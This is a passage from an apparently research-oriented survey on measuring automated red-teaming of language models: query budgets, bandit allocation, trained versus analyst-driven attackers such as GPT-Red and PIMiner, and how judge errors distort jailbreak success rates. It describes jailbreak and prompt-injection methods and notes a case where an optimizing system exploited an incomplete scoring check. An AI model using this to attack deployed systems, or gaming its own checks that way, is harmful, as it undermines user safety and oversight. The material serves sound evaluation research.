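More elaborate ways of dividing the runs can also help. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method for splitting a fixed number of runs between new tasks and repeats. On a set of programming problems, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

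Judging individual attacks takes many more tries than estimating an average. Broadwater found that estimates of how often a model fails on a given safety prompt settled after about 20 to 50 samples. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) considered picking out the difficult problems in a set of 1,023 by how often a model solves them, and estimated how much two independent selections would overlap, as a share of all the problems in either one. The overlap was 63% with eight tries per problem, 73% with sixteen, and 80% with about 40. Reaching 90% would take an estimated 242. The number of tries needed depends on how many problems lie close to the cutoff for being difficult, so a red team's attacks might need more or fewer.

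Small differences are especially expensive. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, show that the number of tries needed to put two candidates in the right order grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of a single try of each candidate, $\Delta$ is the true difference between them and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the difference quadruples the number of tries. By this formula, telling a 30% attack from a 20% attack takes about fifteen times as many tries as telling a 60% attack from a 20% one.

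For this reason, Wang and Lu argue against using much of the budget on repetition. A search that tests every candidate ten times can run only a tenth as many rounds, and the candidates tend to become more alike as the search goes on. Their alternative tests most candidates once and weights each one by its estimated chance of being among the best. In their experiments on numerical optimisation, this did better when noise often misranked candidates and the budget was tight. It could make the search worse when the ranking was already reliable, so they added a short test to choose between the approaches.

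This argument applies only partly to an analyst. A numerical search averages many uncertain candidates into each step, so some errors cancel out. An analyst that reads one misleading pair writes a complete false lesson, which the attacker may follow for many rounds. Wang and Lu's weights are closer to SRTJ's running counts, which let the system use an uncertain rule while it collects more evidence.

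### Measuring the noise first

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, let the noise in each task determine the number of tests. (They are a different team from those behind AutoDAN-Turbo and ASTRA.) Their program, BudgetAPO, improves prompts for ordinary tasks. It first runs the starting prompt on 16 examples and measures the standard deviation of the scores, $\hat{\sigma}$. To bring the standard error down to a target $\tau$, it then tests each new prompt on

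$$s = \left(\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\tau}\right)^2$$

examples, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30. The default target is 10 points. With a budget of 250 calls, ten examples per prompt leave enough for 11 rounds of improvement, and 25 examples leave enough for only 4.

In an ablation on seven tasks, replacing this rule with a fixed 20 examples lowered the average score from 71.6% to 69.8%. Most of the drop came from HotpotQA, where the score fell by 8 points. Scores on the other six tasks fell by about 0.6 points on average, so the benefit of adapting to the noise seems to vary a lot between tasks.

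BudgetAPO also tests the old and new prompts on the same examples. This usually makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard set of examples lowers both scores. An attack loop can also test its old and new strategies on the same goals, although this doesn't remove the randomness of the replies.

The rule would need changes before a red team could use it. For the imaginary employee's message, it gives a reasonable 16 tries. But an attack that works 3% of the time has a 61% chance of failing on all 16 tries of the first test, and the measured noise would then be zero. The program would therefore use the minimum of ten tries, which is far too few to detect a revision that doubled the success rate to 6%.

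### Giving promising attacks more tries

A system can set the number of tries as results come in, rather than in advance. *HERO* (2026), which improves prompts for writing programs, compares four new prompts with the current one on the same 50 examples. It then allocates two more batches of 50 according to the results so far, and accepts the best new prompt only if its estimated gain exceeds one percentage point. After five rounds, it again compares the prompts that passed this threshold and chooses the final one.

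Statisticians study such choices as *bandit* problems, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must choose which to play next. In red teaming, each strategy is a machine and each query is a play. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) describes two common approaches. Racing tests all surviving candidates on a growing set of examples and drops those that are statistically worse, while successive halving drops a fixed fraction at each stage.

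Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to choosing prompts in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*. One version of their system, TRIPLE, uses sequential halving, a form of successive halving that divides the budget equally between stages. In each stage, it tests the remaining candidates equally often, then drops the worse half. With 16 attack strategies and 320 queries, there would be four stages of 80 queries. Each strategy would get 5 tries in the first stage, the best eight would get 10 more each, the best four another 20 each and the last two another 40 each. The two finalists would get 75 tries each in total, compared with 20 if all 16 strategies got the same number.

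Shi and colleagues tested TRIPLE on 12 ordinary language tasks with two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. With 30 candidate prompts and an average of five tries per prompt, sequential halving found prompts that scored about 15% higher, in relative terms, than those found by testing every candidate equally. The advantage shrank as the budget grew and had disappeared at 30 tries per prompt. Two other versions of TRIPLE can handle more candidates than tries by assuming that prompts with similar wording perform similarly. A strategy library could share evidence between related strategies in the same way.

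Shi and colleagues also distinguish between finding the best candidate and getting the most successes during the search. SRTJ's formula for choosing rules resembles methods for the second aim, so it suits a red team that wants to find as many successful attacks as possible. If the team wants one strong strategy at the end, a method like sequential halving is a better fit. Either way, the team needs to retest the winning strategy on goals not used in the search.

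Some red-teaming systems already use bandit methods. *RedTWIZ* (2025), built for a competition with a limited number of interactions, treated each attack strategy as an option for the bandit to choose. It probed each opponent before the tournament began. *Red-Bandit* (2025) chooses between attack styles and reports that it beats a competing method when the query budget allows enough exploration. With a very small budget, a bandit uses most of its queries to find out which attacks work and has few left to run them.

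A small initial test can also be misleading. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) considers an attacker who tries every known technique on a few requests and then uses only the one that works best. For Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers easily found an order of requests that made this attacker choose an inferior technique. They were looking for such an order, so the result doesn't show that the mistake is common. Randomizing the order of requests and continuing to try other techniques occasionally would reduce the risk.

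### More runs or longer runs?

Repeating individual attacks doesn't show how much luck affects the whole search. An analyst that happens to find a good idea in round two may end up with very different strategies from one that misses it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes this distinction and advises researchers to repeat complete runs, because several replies within one run are not repeated trials of the procedure.

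In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a budget between more runs and longer runs. They tested three systems in which a language model keeps rewriting a program to raise its score, much as AutoRISE does with attacks. Each system did 40 separate runs of 200 steps on each of five optimisation tasks, such as planning cheap data transfers between cloud servers. The researchers then used the logs to calculate the expected best score for any smaller number of runs, stopped at any earlier step.

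No single division was best. On a server-scheduling task with a tenth of the full budget, a system called EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. The scores on this task were very close, so the exact numbers may not mean much. The ranking of the systems also changed with the number of runs. These are the scores for the data-transfer task, in thousandths:

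| System | Average of single runs | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

EvoX was the worst choice for a single run but the best for forty. The last column depends on each system's single best run, though, and another forty runs might rank the systems differently. The average is a better guide to how well a system usually works.

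Extra runs also exposed a fault in one of the tests. On a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, AdaEvolve's best program scheduled three and ignored the rest. It scored more than four times as high as any earlier result because the scoring program didn't check that the schedule was complete. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs exploited this fault, so a study with one or two runs would probably have missed it. Running an attack loop more times can likewise produce more replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes, so a red team that keeps the best of many runs needs to read the replies it keeps.

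Oved and colleagues couldn't predict the best division without doing the runs first. A red team could start with a few short runs, see how much their results differ, and extend them only if the success rate is still rising.

### Fixed seeds and temperature zero

An attack's success probability in the deployed product is an average over the replies that customers might get. Fixing the target's random seed or setting its temperature to zero changes the target so that it gives nearly the same reply each time. One try is then enough to see that reply, but it is only one of the replies that the average covers.

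Suppose the garden shop's chatbot runs at a temperature of 1 and the imaginary employee's message works one time in five. With a fixed seed, sending the message ten times will produce ten successes or ten failures, depending on the seed, so the repeats add no information. Using the same seed for two different messages doesn't make the comparison fair either, because the messages give the chatbot different probabilities for its next words, and the same random numbers can favour one message.

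A tester who controls the seed can instead use the same list of, say, twenty seeds for every attack. The results are then reproducible, apart from rounding differences on the server, and still show how often each attack works.

At temperature zero, the problem is more systematic. In the earlier example where one word decides the outcome, the analyst would discard an attack that normally works 20% of the time and overrate one that works 60% of the time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) similarly argues that a model can pass a safety test on its most likely answer and still give harmful answers when sampled normally.

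The overall success rate can hide this change. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) found that the average success rate for single tries stayed mostly flat as the temperature rose, except at the highest settings, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. An analyst that learns from individual attacks would therefore get different evidence at different temperatures.

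Temperature zero is the right setting if the deployed product uses it. It can also serve as a quick first test if the program then checks the promising attacks at the product's normal settings. This first test will still miss attacks that work only occasionally, which repeated tries at the normal temperature could find.

With many current models, testers don't have this choice. Anthropic's documentation says to leave out the temperature setting for Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic warns that some values for its sampling settings produce an error. Users on OpenAI's developer forum report a similar error in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. OpenAI once offered a seed setting, but in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) it promised only "(mostly) consistent outputs" and warned that changes to its systems could alter them. That guide is now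 archived, and a forum user in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* found the setting missing from OpenAI's newer interface. To learn how often an attack works on models like these, a red team has to send it repeatedly.

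## Is a separate analyst better than an attacker that learns by itself or simply tries again?

There are four main alternatives to a separate analyst. The simplest is an attacker that learns nothing and sends new messages until one works. A second, such as PAIR, revises its own attack after reading the target's reply. A third counts how often each known attack succeeds and favours the most successful, without writing any explanation. The fourth is to train the attacker itself with reinforcement learning.

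A fair comparison gives each design the same number of target queries, equally strong models and the same total computation. These totals include anything used for learning beforehand, which can decide the result. Suppose 5% of the attacker's messages to the garden shop's chatbot extract a secret, and an analyst can raise this to 15% after studying 200 practice messages. With four secrets and ten attempts at each, the system with the analyst uses 240 queries and gets any given secret 80% of the time. An attacker without an analyst could use all 240 queries to make 60 attempts at each secret, and would get it 95% of the time. But with 100 secrets, the 200 practice messages would amount to only two per secret, so the attacker without an analyst would have twelve attempts at each and succeed 46% of the time, while the system with the analyst would still succeed 80% of the time.

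*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a measure that gives less credit to successes that take more steps or more queries to the target. The penalty for steps lowers the score of a method that optimises character strings by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points, but does not change the score of a single-step persuasion attack.

### Trying again or revising the attack

An attacker that learns nothing can choose between resending a message and writing a new one. Biroli shows that writing a new one is better if both take the same amount of compute. Suppose half of the possible messages work 40% of the time and the rest never work. Trying one message twice has a 32% chance of at least one success, while trying two different messages has a 36% chance, because the second may work even if the first never would. Resending can still be better if it takes less compute, since the server doesn't have to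 process the same message again. In Biroli's fitted model, the best number is about four replies per message when processing a message takes as much compute as generating a reply.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* directly tests whether an attacker benefits from seeing the target's replies. An attacker with fixed weights tried to make the target break an instruction it had to follow, either through independent attempts or by seeing the result of each attempt before writing the next. With the same number of calls to the target, the attacker that saw its results succeeded on more tasks, and its lead was larger when it had more calls. This is good evidence that a capable attacker gains from revision. However, the tool that returned the results could also provide feedback from judge models and the probabilities of the target's tokens, which an outsider attacking a commercial product often can't see.

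With older models, the evidence is less clear. *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming* (Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues, 2025) rated replies to 100 harmful questions from 1 (harmless) to 5. Asking directly scored 1.07 on average. An attacker that read the replies to its earlier attempts scored 1.84 within five tries. The best method, at 2.07, relied partly on blind repetition. At each turn of a conversation, the attacker wrote five alternatives without seeing the replies to the others, and the program kept the one that drew the most harmful reply. This took up to 25 queries to the target per question, compared with up to five for the attacker that read earlier replies.

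*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* compares two attackers that both revise their attempts. With 256 target queries per objective, an agent that chooses its own next step succeeded on 84% of objectives and PAIR on 54%. The agent needed 30 queries per objective to reach a 50% success rate, while PAIR needed 131. The agent's wider choice of methods may explain the gap, since it could use PAIR itself, several persuasion techniques and repeated sampling.

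Revision can add little if most successes come at the start. In Owiredu-Ashley's 15 conversations, three of the four successes came from the opening message. The fourth followed a refusal and a change of approach, and was the only success in roughly 100 later rounds. But those rounds involved only goals that the opening message had failed to achieve. The study also didn't test restarting conversations instead of continuing them, so it can't show which would have worked better.

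The attacker in that study had weaknesses. It was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on single messages, and it never saw the judges' scores. It refused to write an attack in three rounds. In earlier tests with up to 30 turns, it gradually abandoned its goal after about 15 turns and became friendly and cooperative. A better attacker might have benefited more from the later rounds.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of attacks. TAP's first step, which can include more than one attempt, accounted for 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1. The strongest attack on Fable 5.1 used persuasion techniques and no revision. A learning system is therefore most useful for goals that the first few attempts fail to achieve, which is also where the analysts in AutoRISE and JailbreakSkill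 contributed most.

### Counting successes without explaining them

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records how well its attacks perform. It starts with four published attacks, and a model that reads research papers adds eight more. For each harmful request, another model looks up similar past requests, the success rate and cost of each attack, and the record of each combination. It then picks what to try next and gives a reason, but it doesn't write new strategies from the transcripts.

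The researchers tested the memory's contribution on GPT-4o with requests from HarmBench:

| Version | Requests broken | Model calls per request |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 69% | 16 |
| Without memory | 43% | 24 |
| Random choice of attacks | 12% | 20 |

The version with memory used the fewest calls, so extra attempts can't explain its lead. But the other two versions are weak baselines. PAIR, one of the attacks in the library, broke 53% of requests when it ran alone with a different attacker model. Two fixed attacks without any search broke 37% and 39%, about three times as many as random choice did.

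On Llama-3.1-70B, the best combination of two attacks succeeded on 83% of requests when applied to all of them. The full system, which chose attacks for each request, succeeded on 82%. The 83% may be slightly too high because it is the best result from ten combinations. Even so, much of the memory's value on this model may have come from finding one strong combination, which can be done by counting successes, without an explanation of why the combination works.

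AutoRedTeamer also compared well with AutoDAN-Turbo, which has a separate analyst. It succeeded on more requests against Llama-3.1-70B (82% compared with 67%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (28% compared with 2%), the same share against Mixtral, and fewer against GPT-4o (69% compared with 76%). Zhou and colleagues count 82 preparatory calls for their system and 60,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo. However, AutoRedTeamer started with existing attacks, including one that succeeded on 63% of requests against Llama-3.1-70B on its own, while AutoDAN-Turbo's library started empty. The 82 calls don't include the work of developing those attacks.

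Two other experiments support keeping a record of results. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, a bandit that learned only from successes and failures did better than an attacker that chose known attacks at random. RedEvoAgent's analyst produced a useless document when it lacked each tool's success rate. But a record of results only helps choose between existing attacks. When all of them fail, as most of AutoRISE's original techniques did on GPT-5.4, the system has to invent a new one.

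### A diagnosis from the judge

A judge can also do some of the analyst's work. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, describe a system called JSB, whose judge estimates how likely it is that the target engaged with the request. The judge also rates how relevant, specific and complete the reply is. The program calculates an overall score,

$$m = P_{\text{engage}} \times S,$$

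where $P_{\text{engage}}$ is the probability that the target engaged and $S$ is the specificity of its reply, from 0 to 1.

The attacker receives this score on a scale of 1 to 10, along with a sentence about the reply's main weakness and an instruction for the next attempt. If the score has improved and the target is engaging, the instruction is to get a more specific or more complete reply, depending on which quality is weaker. Otherwise, the program switches to another of its six fixed strategies. It runs six conversations in parallel, and a conversation that has used up its strategies restarts from the best point any of the six has reached. The program carries nothing over to the next request.

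The table shows the average share of requests broken with at most ten target queries. MaliciousInstruct is another set of harmful requests.

| Method | AdvBench, five open models | MaliciousInstruct, five open models | AdvBench, three commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSB | 84.4% | 95.2% | 54.3% |
| TAP | 72.6% | 87.0% | 48.0% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 78.8% | 21.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 59.6% | 72.2% | 23.3% |

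All four methods used the same attacker model, and separate classifiers gave the final verdicts. This is a closer match than in most studies, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnosis. Tan and colleagues varied the query budget, the attacker model and the score at which JSB stops, but they didn't test a version that received only a score. JSB also uses a different judge from the other methods, and each method's judge chooses which attempt the classifiers evaluate. A more accurate judge could therefore raise the success rate even if the attacks were no better.

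Ten queries may also be too few for PAIR, which ran as 30 conversations of up to three messages, so the first ten queries may have included little revision. AutoDAN-Turbo started with 55 strategies that its analyst had written during practice attacks on Llama-2-7B with 150 requests, and the practice queries don't count towards the ten. Yet it did no better than PAIR on the open models overall, so a library of strategies learned on one old model may help little on others.

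JSB's success rate also fell less than those of TAP and PAIR when the attacker was weaker, which supports getting the diagnosis from outside the attacker. When Vicuna-13B replaced Mixtral-8x7B in attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, JSB's rate fell from 86% to 78%, while TAP's fell from 76% to 32% and PAIR's from 57% to 37%. Specific instructions may make up for some of a weak attacker's limitations, though this test covered only one target.

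### Training the attacker

The strongest case for a trained attacker is *GPT-Red*, which OpenAI published in July 2026. GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and trained it through self-play, in which the attacker and its targets learn together. Each practice task has five steps:

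1. The program chooses a task, a target, a harmful goal and a place where the attacker may insert text.
2. The attacker tries out attacks on the target through a tool and reads the results.
3. It submits one final attack. An attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach, earns no reward.
4. The target continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the target earns one for resisting and completing its task.
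5. The program updates both models.

As the targets improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones. In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much like Perez and colleagues' question-writer. Training against many targets encouraged it to look for each target's weaknesses. The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

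OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had tried to hijack AI agents, with GPT-5.1 as the target. With a single attack and no access to the target, the ordinary GPT-5.5 succeeded about as often as the human competitors. It did better when it could use a tool to test its attacks, but GPT-Red did best, even when both made the same number of tool calls. Both began with the same weights, so comparing them is a good test of what the extra training adds, although it leaves out the cost of that training. The comparison with people is looser, because OpenAI doesn't match their time or number of attempts with the model's. OpenAI also notes that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

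In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each did three runs on a set of ten data-theft tasks. In each run, the attacker chose which task to attack next and carried lessons from one task to another. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to succeed on harder ones. Both could carry lessons over, so the difference comes from GPT-Red's training. The test doesn't show how much the lessons helped, or whether a separate analyst would have written better ones.

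OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models more robust. In a smaller experiment, targets trained by self-play became more robust than targets trained against attackers with fixed weights, even when those attackers had the tool. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. When GPT-Red attacked OpenAI's recent models in the competition's scenarios, its success rate fell with each newer model, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. Other changes to the models may explain some of this improvement, and GPT-5.6 was tested against the same attacker it had trained on.

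Results from a much smaller project also favour training. *There are Levels to It* (2025) trained an attacker against an 8-billion-parameter open model and tested it on reasoning models with five tries per request. The attacker succeeded on 35% to 75% of HarmBench requests, depending on the target, compared with 2% to 51% for X-Teaming, an untrained system.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, provide the most direct comparison between a trained attacker and a separate analyst. (They are a different team from the one behind *Phantom Guardrails*.) Their system, PIMiner, also plants instructions for AI agents, and its analyst writes a strategy library after each batch of attacks. On InjecAgent, a set of tests for such attacks, PIMiner succeeded on every case against three small OpenAI models, as did PISmith, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. On the harder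 AgentDojo tests, the results were mixed:

| Target | PIMiner | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-5 nano | 53% | 38% |

PIMiner beat PISmith only on GPT-5 nano, the only one of the three models it had attacked while building its library. Its results on the other two are still impressive, because PISmith trained a separate attacker for each target. But PIMiner's attacker was Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model, and the PISmith figures come from an earlier paper rather than a new test under the same conditions.

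PIMiner is much cheaper to prepare than an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues estimate that PIMiner's practice queries to the targets cost about $20, while reinforcement learning might need roughly 10,000 queries against a model like GPT-5, which would cost more than $100. The $20 doesn't include the subscription that pays for the attacker and analyst.

A team can use both training and a written library. OpenAI found that GPT-Red responds well to general guidance about attack strategies, which an analyst could supply. RedCoder combines a trained attacker with a library, although the library added only about six points on new types of weakness.

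### Has anyone removed only the analyst?

Testing whether a separate analyst helps would require removing it and changing nothing else. Genesis comes close to this test. Removing its Strategist lowered success by 23 points with GPT-4o and 21 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it also removed the strategy library and everything the system had learned from 240 practice tasks.

The attacker in Genesis also does some of the analysis itself. It studies successful strategies from the library and combines them into new ones. Without this step, its success rate with GPT-4o fell from 53.0% to 41.3%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the scores, which also prevented the attacker from revising or combining strategies, the rate fell to 35.1%. It recovered to 50.8% when they stored full records of the target's behaviour instead of scores. An attacker that can read detailed records may therefore depend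 less on scores and rewritten strategies.

ASTRA's ablation comes closer to answering the question. When the attacker received raw logs instead of the analyst's summaries, its performance fell by about ten points. But ASTRA didn't test an attacker that wrote the summaries itself.

PIMiner's attacker keeps its own notes. After each task, the program saves the attacker's final message and its last analysis of what happened, and later attackers can read them. PIMiner also has a library from the separate analyst. Success fell when Wang and colleagues removed either the library or the notes. Removing both lowered it by 19.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and 17.8 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test covered 21 tasks and four targets, so 20 points is about 16 successful attacks.

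This suggests that a library adds something to the attacker's own notes, but the library had two other advantages. It drew on 160 practice attacks, with up to ten attempts each, that were not in the notes. Its author, Claude Opus 4.7, was also a stronger model than either attacker in this test. The gain could come from the extra experience or the stronger author rather than from separating the attacker and the analyst.

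The table shows how closely the main experiments matched the designs they compared.

| Comparison | Target queries during the test | Models | Cost of earlier learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-Red*: attempts in sequence or independent | Equal | Same | None |
| *GPT-Red*: attacker with or without training | Equal | Same starting model | Not counted |
| JSB or TAP | Equal limit | Same attacker, different judges | None |
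| Genesis with or without its Strategist | Equal limit | Same | Not counted |
| PIMiner with or without the library and notes | Equal limit | Stronger model wrote the library | Not counted |

Only the first of these matches all three, and it has no analyst. Good evidence shows that learning from earlier attempts works better than blind repetition, but no experiment on these systems changes only who does the analysis.

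A decisive experiment could start with one fixed set of transcripts, so that every version learns from the same evidence. The same attacker model would then try new goals with one of five kinds of help:

- nothing from the transcripts
- the success rate of each technique
- a plain summary of events, as long as the written lessons
- lessons that the attacker wrote itself, in the session in which it made the attacks
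- lessons from a fresh session of the same model, with the same instructions

Comparing the last two versions would show whether having a separate analyst matters, and comparing the plain summary with the written lessons would show whether the analysis matters. *CyberEvolver* (2026), on agents for cybersecurity tasks, uses this second kind of control, replacing the diagnosis of a run with a plain step-by-step timeline. A sixth version could receive no lessons and use the analyst's share of the computation for extra attempts.

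The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 385 goals per version if the versions were tested on different goals. They would also need several independent sets of lessons for each version, because a model might write an unusually good or bad set by chance.

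Using fixed transcripts would leave out one possible benefit of an analyst. In a working loop, better lessons lead to different attacks, which may give the analyst better evidence. A second stage could test this by running each version for several rounds with the same total budget, counting analysis as part of that budget.

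## What do the resulting success rates show about a target's safety?

A red team that has avoided false lessons and retested its best strategy on new goals still ends up with a success rate, such as 40% of goals. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, argues that this rate is only an estimate of some underlying quantity. People often read it as a fact about the target. Comparing two success rates makes sense only if both accurately estimate comparable quantities.

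They explain this with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. The trial is useful because those figures are also evidence about how future patients will do. But comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would be misleading, however many patients took part. Comparisons between attacks often have this kind of flaw.

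### One try or many

Suppose a fixed attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, independently of the other tries. It fails with probability $1-p$, so it fails $K$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, which is the most PAIR makes for each goal. In 392 tries, the chance is 98%.

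Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, and GCG, which searches for strings of characters, succeeded on 31%. For Generation Exploitation, the original researchers collected eight replies to each request at each of 49 target settings, used a scoring model to pick the most harmful-looking of the 392, and sent that one to the judge. For GCG, they collected a single reply after 500 steps of optimisation. The gap in success rates therefore doesn't show which attack is better.

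Sending the same request many times can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at an unusually high temperature, and 83% of the requests drew at least one reply that the judge counted as a success. An earlier study had tried the same requests once each and reported a 31% success rate. It also tested 17 attack methods, of which the best reached 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, an attack method that gets 50 tries per request should at least succeed more often than sending the unaltered request 50 times.

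The formula above applies to one goal. If goal $i$ has success probability $p_i$, the expected share of $N$ goals broken within $K$ tries is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right].$$

The average success rate on a single try doesn't determine how many goals an attacker can break with repeated tries. Two chatbots could each fail on 5% of single tries. If one has a 5% chance of failing on each try, whatever the goal, 100 tries per goal will break about 99% of the goals. If the other always fails on one goal in twenty and never on the rest, 100 tries per goal will break only 5%.

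Real targets tend to fall in between, as CAISI's hijacking tests showed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every scenario had a 4.7% chance on every attempt, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would be 38% and 99%.

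### The same attacks under three judges

For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight attacks on 50 harmful requests against three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B). They measured success in three ways. Keyword matching counts any reply that contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A trained classifier gives each reply a risk score. The third judge is a larger Qwen3 model that follows the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, an existing test of how useful a harmful reply is. It decides whether the reply is a refusal ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5. Under the published instructions, the combined score is

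$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

and the attack succeeds if $z$ is above 0.5.

The table shows five of the eight attacks. Each figure is a share of 150 cases, one for each combination of request and model.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
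| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation had the highest success rate of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the lowest under the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. The judges also differ in more than strictness, since nested fiction never succeeded under the classifier but did fairly well under the Qwen3 judge.

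The way tries are allotted can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, nested fiction with one reply per request succeeded on 32% of requests, and rewriting with five separate searches of up to five rounds each succeeded on 64%. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed nested fiction five replies and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds. Nested fiction succeeded on 66% of requests and rewriting on 16%. Rewriting lost starting points as well as tries, so the experiment can't show which loss mattered more.

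They also sent each request to Llama 2-7B 100 times without any attack, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. With one reply per request, the success rate had been 0% by all three judges. With 100 replies, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some replies that passed the keyword test were incoherent text containing words from the request. Even so, the rise from 0% to about half suggests that one refusal is weak evidence of how a model will respond to repeated requests.

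Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested small models on few requests and ran the whole experiment only once, so they don't claim the differences are statistically significant. They also note that nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting, and that the same model wrote the persuasive messages and guided PAIR's search, so the final scores aren't fully independent of the attacks. The gap for translation is too large to be due to chance, and the replies largely explain it, but smaller gaps in the table are less reliable.

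### What judge errors do to the rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true share of successful attempts. If the judge catches a share $t$ of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the failures, the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Two equally safe targets can therefore get different scores. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both targets and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge labels 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures as successes on one target, but 76% and 16% on the other. Similarly, two judges often mislabeled the distinctive safe replies of Claude 2.1, an old model, as harmful.

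The list of goals can also make a rate misleading. In one set of supposedly harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten on political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two would clearly be acceptable, and answering the other seven would be borderline. A high success rate on those requests therefore doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

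If people label a sample of replies, a red team can estimate $t$ and $f$ and solve the equation for $\alpha$. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes a multi-turn attack, does this with 279 labelled replies. The judge caught 104 of 122 violations and wrongly flagged 15 of the 157 other replies. The corrected success rate is between about 68% and 73%. Errors of this size matter fairly little when the true rate is that high. But if attacks on a much safer target succeeded 2% of the time, the same error rates would produce a measured rate of 11%, and most of the recorded successes would be false. In practice, $f$ would probably be lower for such a target, as with AutoRISE's harder targets, because most replies would be plain refusals.

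Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to count a failed attempt as a success, as happened in *AgenticRed*. If the judge's errors are independent, the formula for $K$ tries applies with $f$ in place of $p$. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a judge with a 1% error rate would count almost 40% of goals as broken after 50 tries per goal, even if no attempt had worked.

### How a loop learns its judge's mistakes

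We have so far assumed that the judge's error rate is constant. It can rise in a loop with an analyst, because the analyst studies whatever outputs the judge accepts and the attacker then produces more like them.

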